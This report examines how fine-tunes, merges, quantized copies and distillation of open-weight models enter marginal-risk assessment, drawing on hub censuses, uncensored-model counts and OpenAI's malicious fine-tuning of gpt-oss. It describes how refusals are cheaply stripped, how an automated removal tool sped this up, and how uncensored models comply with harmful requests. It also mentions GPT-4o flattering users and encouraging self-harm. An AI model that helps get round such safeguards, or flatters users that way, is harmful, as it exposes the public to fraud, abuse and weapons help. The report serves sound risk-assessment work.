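# Fine-tunes, merges, quantized copies and distillation in the risk assessment of open-weight AI models

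## What does a marginal-risk assessment compare, and what is a derivative?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and change it. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China release open-weight models, as Meta has with its Llama series, and OpenAI released two in August 2025 under the name gpt-oss. People often call these models open source, though most developers don't release the training data and code that the term usually implies. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on servers that its developer controls, and users can reach it only through an app or a programming interface (API).

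People who download a model often use it to make other models, called derivatives. They train it further on legal documents, or train it to stop refusing harmful requests. They compress it to run on a cheaper computer, merge it with another model, or train their own model on its answers. A developer or government institute estimating how much danger a release would add to the world has to decide whether to include derivatives and, if so, how to account for models that strangers have not made yet.

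### Why a release cannot be recalled

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the closed model behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the company's release of gpt-oss-120b a few months later. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could not have withdrawn it, because the company had no control over copies that users had downloaded. Users were downloading the model more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the best-known model hub (a site where people publish and download models).

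A hub can still delete a model file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence with an advisory panel from some 30 countries, rates deletion as a significant barrier to casual malicious users but a poor one to determined users, who can find a copy elsewhere or keep their own. A developer can publish repaired weights but cannot make anyone install them. The filters that screen requests and answers are separate software from the model, so anyone running the model on their own hardware, unlike a user of a closed service, can switch them off.

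A developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them after release, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. An assessment of an open release therefore has to be roughly right at the time of release, because if it turns out to be wrong, the developer can do little more than warn people.

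### Marginal risk and its baseline

Marginal risk is the difference between two worlds:

marginal risk = R(world with the release) − R(world without the release)

R stands for risk, the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Nobody observes both the world with the release and the world without it, so at least one side of the subtraction is always an estimate, and before the release both are. The baseline is the set of tools and models that an assessor assumes people would have without the release.

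An example with invented figures shows how much a marginal-risk estimate depends on what is compared. Let R be the expected number of victims of some online fraud in a year, in thousands. Without modern AI, R would be 10. With the AI models already available, R is 16. If the developer offered its new model only through an API that it monitors, R would be 17. If the developer published the weights and everyone used the model as shipped, R would be 18. If somebody then made an uncensored version, a derivative that no longer refuses harmful requests, R would rise to 21.

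| World without the release | R without | Marginal risk, model as shipped (R = 18) | Marginal risk, uncensored version in circulation (R = 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No modern AI (a pre-AI baseline) | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Models already available (a post-AI baseline) | 16 | 2 | 5 |
| The same model behind an API | 17 | 1 | 4 |

Two honest assessors could report 8 and 2 for the same release, both with correct arithmetic. The uncensored version adds 3 in every row, which raises the top figure by a little over a third and quadruples the bottom one. The closer the baseline is to the release, the larger the proportional error from leaving derivatives out.

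*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents the marginal-risk framework, adapted from threat modelling in computer security. The framework assesses how far open models raise the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. Twenty-five people from 16 organisations wrote the paper while the United States and the European Union were debating whether to restrict open models.

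Their framework has six steps. In the case of personalised scam emails, an analyst first names the threat and the attacker, perhaps a lone fraudster with little money. The second step is to assess how much of this fraud happens without open models, and the third is to identify the defences already in place, such as spam filters and criminal law. Only then does the analyst look for evidence that open models add to the risk. The fifth step is to judge how easily defenders could adapt, possibly with open models of their own. Finally, the analyst writes down the assumptions, for instance about how fast the cost of running a model will fall.

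Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that these six studies could not by themselves establish an added risk, not that the studies were wrong. The choice of baseline helps explain much of the disagreement over open models. If one researcher finds that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and another replies that the same information is on the internet, they can both be right. The first is assessing what the model provides, while the second is comparing it with what was already available.

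The framework is less helpful on derivatives. One of its examples of a real marginal risk is fine-tuning models to make intimate images of specific people, so it included derivatives from the start. But none of its six steps covers how to count them, and the analyst is free to choose the baseline, either the world as it is or a hypothetical one in which the developer offers only an API.

Official bodies quickly took up the concept, with reservations. In 2024 the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, published *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which weighed marginal risks and benefits but called them "extremely difficult" to quantify, and recommended that the government monitor open models and gather evidence. The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) has a section on how open-weight models affect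 AI risks. The 2026 edition's glossary defines marginal risk as the extent to which a release increases risk beyond what "existing models or other technologies" already pose. This definition includes existing models in the baseline, as in the middle row of the table. The same edition warns that small increases, each acceptable alone, can add up over successive releases. According to Tse and colleagues, most evaluations do not yet systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models.

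If the baseline includes existing models, it matters how far closed models are ahead of open ones. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, put the lag of open models on hacking tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI's follow-up in December, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that the gap had broadly held. On a general index of capability, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, placed the same open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind. A closed model with equal skills is an imperfect stand-in for an open one because its developer can watch for misuse and ban the user. Assessors therefore have to judge whether a capability behind such controls counts as "already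 available", since subtracting the baseline risk does not settle that question.

### Four kinds of derivative

A fine-tune is a model that has been trained further on additional data. A hospital might train an open model on several thousand medical notes so that it drafts new ones in the hospital's format. Many uncensored versions are fine-tunes, though people can also remove refusals by editing the weights directly.

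A quantized copy is the same model stored with fewer bits per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up about 140 gigabytes, which requires server hardware. At 4 bits each it takes up about 35 gigabytes, and a well-equipped desktop computer can run it, usually with some loss of quality.

A merge combines the weights of two or more models. For example, someone might take a fine-tune that is good at mathematics and another that is good at Japanese, and average each weight in one with the matching weight in the other, hoping to get one model with both skills. The models generally need a common ancestor, because otherwise their weights do not correspond.

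Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. For example, a university group could ask a large model a hundred thousand physics questions and train a small model to imitate its answers.

Fine-tunes, quantized copies and merges are made from the parent model's weights, so they would not exist if those weights had not been released or stolen. A distilled model, or student, is trained on the outputs of another model, its teacher. The student's maker doesn't need the teacher's weights and can collect outputs from a closed model through an API, even where the provider's terms forbid it. To attribute a student to an open release, an assessor therefore also has to ask whether its maker would otherwise have used another teacher.

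It is also harder to prove which model a student came from. Developers can plant an identifying pattern in a model's weights, and a fine-tune starts out with that pattern, although such patterns do not reliably survive modification. A student has no copy of the teacher's weights, so it does not inherit the pattern. Researchers are working on ways to infer whether one model is a fine-tune or a distillation of another, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A model can also derive from two developers' releases. If the university group starts from somebody else's small open model, the result is both a fine-tune of that model and a distillation of the large one.

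### Ceiling and reach

A derivative can change how dangerous a model is by changing its ceiling or its reach. The ceiling is the highest dangerous capability that any modification can draw from the model. Tse and colleagues argue that assessors should measure an open model against this "upper envelope" of what the weights make possible, regardless of how the model behaves as released. Reach is the number of people with the skill, money and hardware to use the capability.

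Suppose that the 70-billion-parameter model, after expert fine-tuning, can break into a small company's network, and somebody publishes a compressed 35-gigabyte copy of the fine-tune. Compression adds no capability, so the ceiling stays the same, but reach grows from people with access to a server to people with a good desktop computer. The ceiling can also rise while reach barely changes, for example if a well-funded laboratory finds a training method that gets more capability out of the same weights and keeps both the method and the result to itself.

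AISI let models attack a simulated company network and estimated that a long run would cost, at list prices, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far into the network. Its capability was therefore less of a concern, but far more people can afford to run it repeatedly.

Reach also depends less on skill than one might expect. Tse and colleagues sort the possible users of an open model into ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources like those of a developer. They stress that one group can use another's work. A professional team can strip the safeguards once and publish the result, which ordinary users then only have to download. Tse and colleagues are somewhat reassured that the largest open models need a lot of computing power and expertise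 to run, which concentrates misuse among the well-resourced. This is less reassuring if somebody else publishes a smaller derivative that keeps most of the capability.

### One test date, many later models

Before a release, an assessor usually tests the model that the developer intends to publish. Some developers also fine-tune their own model for harm, a test known as malicious fine-tuning, to estimate the upper limit of its harmful capabilities. Both tests cover one or a few versions of the model, using the methods and data the assessor had at the time.

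Ordinary tests, which put questions to a model and grade the answers, can show only a lower bound on its worst behaviour. Tests that tamper with the weights give a better estimate of the upper bound. Tse and colleagues want these tests to cover quantization, merging and distillation as well as fine-tuning, because current safeguards typically fail against at least one of them. They acknowledge that even a good comparison on release day does not establish how much harm will follow downstream. The published lag has a similar weakness, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks its figures probably understate their capabilities slightly.

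Derivatives appear after the original model is released, and nobody has a full view of them. Casper and colleagues describe how hard it is to track where open models spread and what people use them for. But modified versions of open image generators are known to have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, so a test of the original generators would have examined different models from the ones offenders came to use.

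## How many derivatives does an open release produce, and how quickly?

Almost all the evidence on the number of derivatives comes from Hugging Face, which keeps a public record for each model it hosts. Hugging Face held about 1.86 million models in July 2025. *Spanner* (2026), a paper on tracing the ancestry of language models, reports 3,265,679 by 23 November 2026. Only 441,895 of these were labelled for text generation, the category that includes chatbots. Many of the rest make images, transcribe speech or classify text.

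### Family trees

Someone who uploads a derivative can add a tag naming the parent model and the kind of change, such as fine-tuning or quantization. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected these tags across 1.86 million models and linked each child to its parent, producing a large set of family trees. Each tree starts from a base model that names no parent. A merge has two or more parents, so it connects separate trees.

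One of their examples is Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. Its tree contained the base model and 146 derivatives, and was five generations deep. Five fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies came directly from the base model. Sixteen of these eighteen had no derivatives of their own. The other 128 derivatives all descended from the remaining two, both fine-tunes.

Some family trees of models on the hub are nearly 40 generations deep, but most derivatives are close to the base model. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) measured the depth of 314,000 models. It found that 55% of language models were one step from a base model and just over 5% were at least five steps away. Among image models, more than 96% were one step away.

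Laufer and colleagues note that merges are much rarer than other derivatives but give no overall shares. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, later counted each kind of derivative on the whole hub in February 2026. Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, reused the July 2025 data to count the links that start from a text-generation model.

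| Kind of derivative | Models on the whole hub, February 2026 (Wei and colleagues) | Links from text-generation parents, July 2025 (Cebrian) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes | 243,502 (37%) | 22,928 (51%) |
| Adapters | 270,177 (41%) | 97 (under 1%) |
| Quantized copies | 124,908 (19%) | 10,487 (23%) |
| Merges | 14,455 (2%) | 11,594 (26%) |

An adapter is a lightweight kind of fine-tune, a small file of extra weights that works on top of the unchanged parent. About four in five derivatives on the hub are fine-tunes, counting adapters. Merges make up a far larger share among language models, partly because each merge counts once for every parent, and partly because people who work with language models merge much more. Horwitz and colleagues found merging about 35 times as common among language models as among image models. Adapters are nearly absent from the last column, probably because labels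 are missing rather than because people rarely make them.

Wei and colleagues found 61,386 base models with at least one recorded derivative, with an average of roughly ten each. Hardly any model is close to that average. About 96% of the models on the hub have no recorded derivatives, and a few have thousands. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links between a fine-tune and its parent, and nearly 120 million pairs of fine-tunes with the same parent, so the average fine-tune shares its parent with about 1,250 others.

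People also tend to build on the original model rather than on somebody's derivative. Wei and colleagues took the 29,286 models that have both a parent and children, and looked at what others built in the 90 days after each one appeared. A model scored −1 if everyone kept building on its parent, and +1 if everyone switched to the new model. The average was −0.53.

Converting these figures into a number per release takes some care because developers also make derivatives of their own models. For example, the hub's records list Alibaba's chat version of Qwen2.5-7B as a fine-tune of Alibaba's base model. Laufer and colleagues also treat each size of a model as a separate root, so a developer who publishes a model in six sizes starts six trees.

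### Which models people download

A tree counts an unused derivative the same as one with a million users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) instead uses Hugging Face's download logs from June 2020 to August 2025, which contain about 2.2 billion downloads after repeats by the same user on the same day are removed. It also excludes models with fewer than 200 downloads, which make up more than half of the models on the hub but only 2.4% of the downloads.

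A download of a Llama fine-tune can be credited either to whoever made the fine-tune or to Meta. Longpre and colleagues credited base models when they tracked developers' shares of downloads over time. Google, Meta and OpenAI together once had 40 to 60% of downloads, but by 2025 their share was marginal. The share of developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to more than half. In 2025 downloads began to concentrate again, around Chinese models. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen took 14% of downloads of models less than a year old.

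Derivatives account for a good part of this traffic. Three organisations that mainly repackage other people's models, often by quantizing them, received over 22% of recent downloads. Quantized models rose from about 1% of downloads in 2023 to 12% in 2025. Horwitz and colleagues found that half of the models with descendants had fewer downloads than their descendants combined. An assessor who tests only the published version of a popular model may therefore be testing a version that only a minority of its eventual users will run.

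### Missing parents

All the trees depend on uploaders naming the parent model, and most don't. Wei and colleagues could find a parent for only 750,495 of 2,556,240 models, or 29%, and Horwitz and colleagues had also put the share below 30%. *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on checking ancestry from the weights, describes the record of which model was fine-tuned from which as "almost entirely on the honor system". Hugging Face has asked volunteers to fill in missing entries by hand.

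A model with no named parent may be new, or it may be a derivative whose uploader left the field blank. Cebrian found no recorded parent for about 60% of models that handle both images and text, although many such models reuse an existing language model. Parentage is sometimes disputed. In July 2025 an anonymous group pointed to a close statistical match between a Huawei model and one of Alibaba's, and Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's.

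Distillation is largely missing from these studies because the tags record only links between weights. If a student model was built from a small open model, it can be listed as a fine-tune of that model, with no link to the teacher. The recorded totals are therefore a minimum, and they are close to useless for counting distilled models.

Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative model's documentation is on average about half as long as its parent's. Derivatives also tend to have more permissive licences than their parents, even where the parent's licence requires anyone who passes the model on to keep its restrictions.

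### A census of uncensored versions

The most detailed count of uncensored versions is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs. It covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The researchers searched the hub for 55 keywords, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything that 15 prolific uploaders had published. They found 17,727 candidate repositories (a repository is one page on the hub with its files). OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the candidates into categories and rejected 30% as false hits.

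The remaining 12,360 consisted of 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed redistributions, 547 merges and 178 malicious datasets. A compressed redistribution is a copy, usually quantized, of a model that already lacks its safeguards. There were about 2.4 for each original, but the number varied widely. One producer's 192 originals had roughly 1,800 copies, more than nine each. Without that producer, the average drops to just under two.

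Most people who remove safeguards from models do not also make the compressed copies. At least 1,055 accounts produced original uncensored models, 61% of them only once, and 24% of these accounts also repackaged models. Copying is much more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of all compressed redistributions. The largest takes requests from the public, and the third largest has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, only 6% of them uncensored. Some of the supply of compressed uncensored models is therefore a by-product of a general service that compresses whatever people want to run at home.

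Producers work with base models that are already popular. Western models were the base for 57% of the repositories and Chinese models for 38%. Llama was the largest Western family, and Qwen was the dominant Chinese one. The share of new repositories based on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025 and has since stayed near half. About 41% of all entries had between three and eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop or an ordinary graphics card.

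The totals seem reliable to an order of magnitude, but a figure like 3,471 is only approximate. 10a Labs counted repositories, so the same model in two formats counts twice. GPT-5 assigned the labels in a single pass, and nobody checked them against human judgement, so the error rate is unknown. The keyword search also misses uncensored models with innocuous names, and the census did not cover other hubs or private copies. Two earlier surveys that 10a Labs cites support the order of magnitude, having found 8,608 and about 11,000 uncensored models under their own definitions.

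### How fast they appear

Removing a model's refusals took some knowledge of its internals until November 2025, when an automated tool reduced the work to a single command. Producers had published about 89 original models with refusals removed per month over the previous 22 months, and they published about 338 per month over the next four and a half. The number of producers rose from around 640 to over 1,055. Users of the tool were also more likely to publish more than one model; 48.7% published only one, compared with 69 to 75% of those who used fine-tuning.

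The tool does not appear to explain the whole increase, since it accounted for only 54% of new originals in early 2026. If the rest came from older methods, those methods alone produced about 150 models a month, well above the earlier average. The supply of open models to modify was also growing. However, 10a Labs could not identify the method behind a fifth of the originals, so the tool's true share may be higher.

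Other counts support this. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report from May, reported that over 6,000 models on the hub had one popular type of safeguard removal, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that by July more than 6,500 models carried one of three tags that uploaders use for uncensored versions. These counts depend on how uploaders label their models and include copies as well as originals, so they are not directly comparable with the 3,471.

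An assessor would most like to know how long the first uncensored version of a release takes to appear. Nobody seems to have measured this across releases, but gpt-oss provides one example. OpenAI released it on 5 August 2025, the date of its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A catalogue kept by the software company PromptLayer lists a compressed copy of an uncensored gpt-oss-20b with a creation date of 7 August. The account that published this copy had started from another account's uncensored version, so within two days of the release one person had removed the safeguards and another had repackaged the result for home computers. The copy has since been downloaded about 52,000 times.

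gpt-oss-20b was a much-publicised release and is small enough for hobbyists to handle, so the case is no guide to obscure or very large models. But the case also predates the automated tool by three months. According to WYSU, the tool can take as little as a few minutes, and 10a Labs found one account that had applied it to 72 families of base models in 79 days. It would be reasonable to assume that a prominent model of moderate size will have an uncensored version within a week of release.

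### Why copies outlast the original

A quantized copy runs without the original and is usually hosted under a different account, often in several file formats and sometimes on another registry that Hugging Face does not control. Deleting the original therefore leaves the copies online unless someone finds and deletes each one.

The original page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, is gone from the hub, yet Horwitz and colleagues found 3,038 models there still listed with it as their parent. Longpre and colleagues list two newer uploads under the same name, which together accounted for 3.5% of all downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. More broadly, 1,612 of the 33,870 models listed as a source for others no longer existed on the hub.

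One of the three biggest accounts repackaging uncensored models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data. The account had published 936 compressed copies, and 10a Labs reports that further copies of these remain elsewhere, but does not count them. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) provides a better measurement, from an online community that makes synthetic sexual images of real people. Of the image models its members shared on one platform, 63.0% had at some point disappeared from the site that first published them but could still be downloaded through other links. This is not a survival rate for deleted models in general, because members had good reason to share the ones that were hard to find.

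Deleting an original still removes it from the hub if nobody has copied it, and some originals have no copies even though the average is 2.4. A few accounts do most of the copying, so 10a Labs concludes that changes at the level of those accounts would affect far more of the supply than action against producers. Stokel-Walker describes the hub's removal of one model marketed for cyberattacks, while many others remained.

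### From uploads to uses

These numbers don't measure what people do with the models on their own computers, so 10a Labs looked for indirect evidence on GitHub. It identified 1,643 applications, out of 44,705 candidates, that use or recommend an uncensored model. Of these, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% were document-processing programs.

10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud or writing malware, or to produce content that depends on the absence of safeguards. The other 75% could serve harmless or harmful ends. 10a Labs classified the applications by their purpose and did not observe anybody coming to harm. Most of the applications look obscure. The 1,643 applications had some 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a "like") in total, or about seven each.

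New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise accelerated in mid-2025, months before the automated tool led to a surge in uncensored models. By mid-2025, a registry for running models at home had matured, so a developer could add an uncensored model to a program with one command. Thirty percent of the applications used a single family of uncensored models, which was available in the registry by default. The number of original models is therefore a poor guide to use, and it matters more whether someone has put a model where it is easy to install.

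The search covered only public code and cut off long lists of results, so it probably missed many applications in Chinese and Japanese. Criminals also have little reason to publish their tools, so the 411 may not include the most harmful ones.

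## Do uncensored and specialised fine-tunes add risk beyond the released weights?

There is a good case for leaving uncensored versions out of an assessment. Refusal training changes how a model responds to certain requests but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so removing the refusals exposes capabilities that the developer had already released. If the developer measured the worst that anyone could do with the weights before publishing them, that measurement covers every later uncensored version, and adding those versions to the assessment would count the same capability twice.

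By definition, no derivative can exceed a model's ceiling. But a developer can try only a few modifications, so the argument that derivatives add no risk beyond the released weights depends on how close those attempts come to that ceiling.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI tried to estimate this maximum before it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe fine-tuning the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used the training software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

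First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Then they trained it further in each field. For biology they gave it specialist datasets and practice searching the web. For cybersecurity they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to find hidden text.

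The biology training made a large difference on some tests. One test requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned model scored below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training on data made for that task. Overall, it scored slightly below o3, a closed OpenAI model. Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains partly to the end of refusals and partly to greater skill in biology.

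Wallace and colleagues found hardly any gain in cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, but within the margin of error. In simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed a single attack without hints. Removing refusals could not help because gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks. Most failures came from general problems, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too early. An attacker could let the model try repeatedly, but the researchers estimated that it would take 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set.

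OpenAI's threshold for concern is High capability, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned model with rival open models and judged that the release would add little to the biological risk.

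METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, so the review could not propose a much longer or more expensive test. Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short of the maximum because their training data was small, their tools were simple, and they did not try giving the model the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data.

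Even a serious attempt to measure the ceiling therefore gives only an estimate for one model. The cyber result reflects the weak general abilities of an open model from mid-2025. Open models have improved since, so a developer releasing one in late 2026 would have to run the test again.

### The same capability in more hands

The "already in the weights" argument addresses capability but overlooks access. Publishing an uncensored version does not increase the model's maximum capability, but it lets more people get close to it.

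OpenAI's imagined attacker, with millions to spend and a top laboratory's methods, is closest to the best-resourced of the four user groups that Tse and colleagues distinguish. Removing refusals alone takes far fewer resources. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, cites a team that stripped most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model in 2024 for under $200. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers led by the university and the safety organisation FAR.AI later tested 21 leading open-weight models and found that people could modify every one to get past its safeguards. Skilled developers can therefore remove refusals on their own.

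Suppose 10,000 ordinary users, 100 skilled developers, ten professional teams and two well-resourced groups want to use a new model for fraud (these figures are invented). If the ordinary users cannot remove the model's refusals themselves, only the other 112 parties can use it freely. Once one of those parties uploads an uncensored version, all 10,112 can, although the model is no more capable than before.

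The real jump would be smaller. Ordinary users can often get past a model's refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts written by others for this purpose, so some of the 10,000 would have managed anyway. An uncensored version is more convenient and reliable, which probably matters most to people who want to send many requests or build a program around the model. Later uncensored versions add much less than the first good one. The thousands of uncensored models in 10a Labs' census are largely substitutes for each other, so an assessor should not multiply the risk by their number.

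How much a fine-tune's reach matters depends on the harm. OpenAI assumed an expert attacker, but its biology threshold concerns how much a model helps novices. If a model fine-tuned by experts cannot give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, a cruder uncensored version won't either, however many novices download it. The worst-case test is then enough, provided it came close to eliciting the model's full capability. Once that capability passes the threshold, reach becomes decisive. Fraud, harassment and simple malware have no comparable threshold. Models have been able to write scam emails for years, and the damage depends mainly on how many people use them to do so and how often.

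Tse and colleagues conclude that thresholds for open models may need to be lower than for closed ones, because a single release exposes the model to all four groups at once. Size still limits how many people can run the largest models, and few could run an uncensored Kimi K3 at home. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced this model in July 2026, and it has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls. Even at 4 bits each, these take up about 1,400 gigabytes, some 40 times as much as a 70-billion-parameter model compressed for a desktop computer.

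However, they could pay someone else to run it. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned an uncensored version of an open model and sells access to it online. Other people then made 73 repackaged copies of that version. 10a Labs also found 110 applications on GitHub that mention a connection to the messaging service Telegram, which lets people with no technical skill use an uncensored model by sending it messages. Hosting removes the hardware barrier, but it involves an operator whom the police or a payment company can find, which isn't the case when people run a copy on their own computers.

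### How often uncensored models comply

Uploaders choose the label "uncensored", so testing is needed to show whether these models behave differently. Sokhansanj surveyed the modified language models on Hugging Face and chose 20 to test, plus five unmodified ones for comparison. The selection covered the main model families and favoured large, recent models that could still run on high-end home hardware.

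Each model received 50 unsafe requests, such as requests for election disinformation, criminal instructions or ways around regulations. Almost all were worded plainly, with no attempt to trick the model. GPT-5 graded the answers, and in a sample of 300, its grades for compliance matched Sokhansanj's own in 99.7% of cases. On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%.

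The 19.2% average overstates how readily most of the unmodified models complied with harmful requests. One of the five, a distillation published by DeepSeek, complied with 39% of requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. Some requests tested adherence to Chinese rules on social stability or the labelling of deepfakes, and the unmodified models complied with these requests relatively often. For harmful instructions, a category that includes phishing scripts, compliance rose from almost zero in the unmodified models to more than 75% in the modified ones.

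Two other groups measured the same thing with different models and questions. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 55 harmful requests to each of 84 uncensored and 22 ordinary models. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) themselves removed the safeguards from Llama and Qwen models and compared each model before and after.

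| Study | Requests | Ordinary models complied | Uncensored models complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | 50, on many kinds of harm | 19.2% | 80.0% |
| Lin and colleagues | 55, on many kinds of harm | 23.1% | 69.3% |
| Dombrowski and colleagues (Llama 3) | 283, on biological weapons | mostly under 5% | up to 95% |

The studies differ in what counts as complying. Lin and colleagues counted any answer that did not contain one of 227 typical refusal phrases, so some useless answers would count as complying. They also had GPT-4o rate how harmful the answers were on a scale from 1 to 5, and the uncensored models averaged 4.24, compared with 1.94 for the ordinary ones. All three studies still found a large effect. The before-and-after comparison by Dombrowski and colleagues also rules out the possibility that uploaders merely chose models that were already lax.

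None of the compliance rates measures whether an answer would work, because a confident wrong answer counts as compliance just as a correct one does. Sokhansanj found that only about 3% of the modified models' responses were errors or nonsense, so the modification had not broken the models, but this doesn't show that their answers would work.

Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on harmless data can also unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service may publish a partly uncensored version without knowing it. Searches for words like "uncensored" would not find that version, but people looking for an unrestricted model would be unlikely to find it either.

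### Why larger models have a wider gap

Sokhansanj found no systematic link between a modified model's size and how often it complied. The sixth most compliant model had about 14 billion parameters, fewer than many models that complied less often. But Dombrowski and colleagues found that removing safeguards makes more difference in larger models. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things.

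Dombrowski and colleagues wanted to estimate how much accurate help a model would give with a dangerous request. Testing this directly would have required a set of dangerous questions with correct answers, which would itself be hazardous to publish. They used a substitute:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is the difference in a model's score before and after its safeguards are removed. The score is the model's rate of compliance with openly harmful requests multiplied by its accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions about related biology, chemistry or computer security.

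Removing safeguards barely changed accuracy, which supports the claim that the knowledge was already in the weights. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model (1 billion parameters) to about 85% for the largest (405 billion). If both complied with 95% of harmful requests after modification, their effective capability would be 0.52 and 0.81. With safeguards in place, nearly all the Llama models had an effective capability below 0.05, whatever their size.

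An assessor who tests only the version as shipped would therefore see almost no difference between a small model and a large one. The difference appears once somebody removes the refusals. This is the best argument for a worst-case test, and assessors who skip one will miss more risk as models improve.

The exact numbers are less reliable. A model that guesses on questions with four options gets 25% right, so an accuracy of 55% overstates what the smallest model knows. Multiplying the two figures also assumes that a model answers dangerous questions as well as harmless ones, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may exaggerate the danger. They tested two model families, and both are now old.

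Removing safeguards can also make a model worse. Dombrowski and colleagues tried two methods. The first typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, while the second had almost no effect on quality. Some of the uncensored models in circulation are probably less useful than the models they were made from, but anyone can avoid this loss by using the second method.

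### Fine-tunes that add a new skill

A fine-tune can also add something that the released weights did not contain. The clearest documented case comes from image generators. A general image model may be able to draw a film star, but it cannot draw a private individual who did not appear in its training data. Somebody with a small set of photographs of that individual and a good home computer can train an adapter that lets the model produce realistic pictures of them in any situation.

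In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted models of real people on a large hub for image generators. Up to December 2024 they found 34,439 with the tag "Celebrity", which marks such models. Four fifths were adapters, and users had downloaded the models 14.9 million times since November 2022. However, more than a thousand of the models also had tags pointing to Instagram, and one person whom an uploader had labelled a celebrity had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

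Hawkins and colleagues examined 15,349 variants of the popular image model families Stable Diffusion and Flux on two hubs. They identified 2,083 as models of real people, and 96% of these depicted women. They found no sign in the descriptions that anyone had consented.

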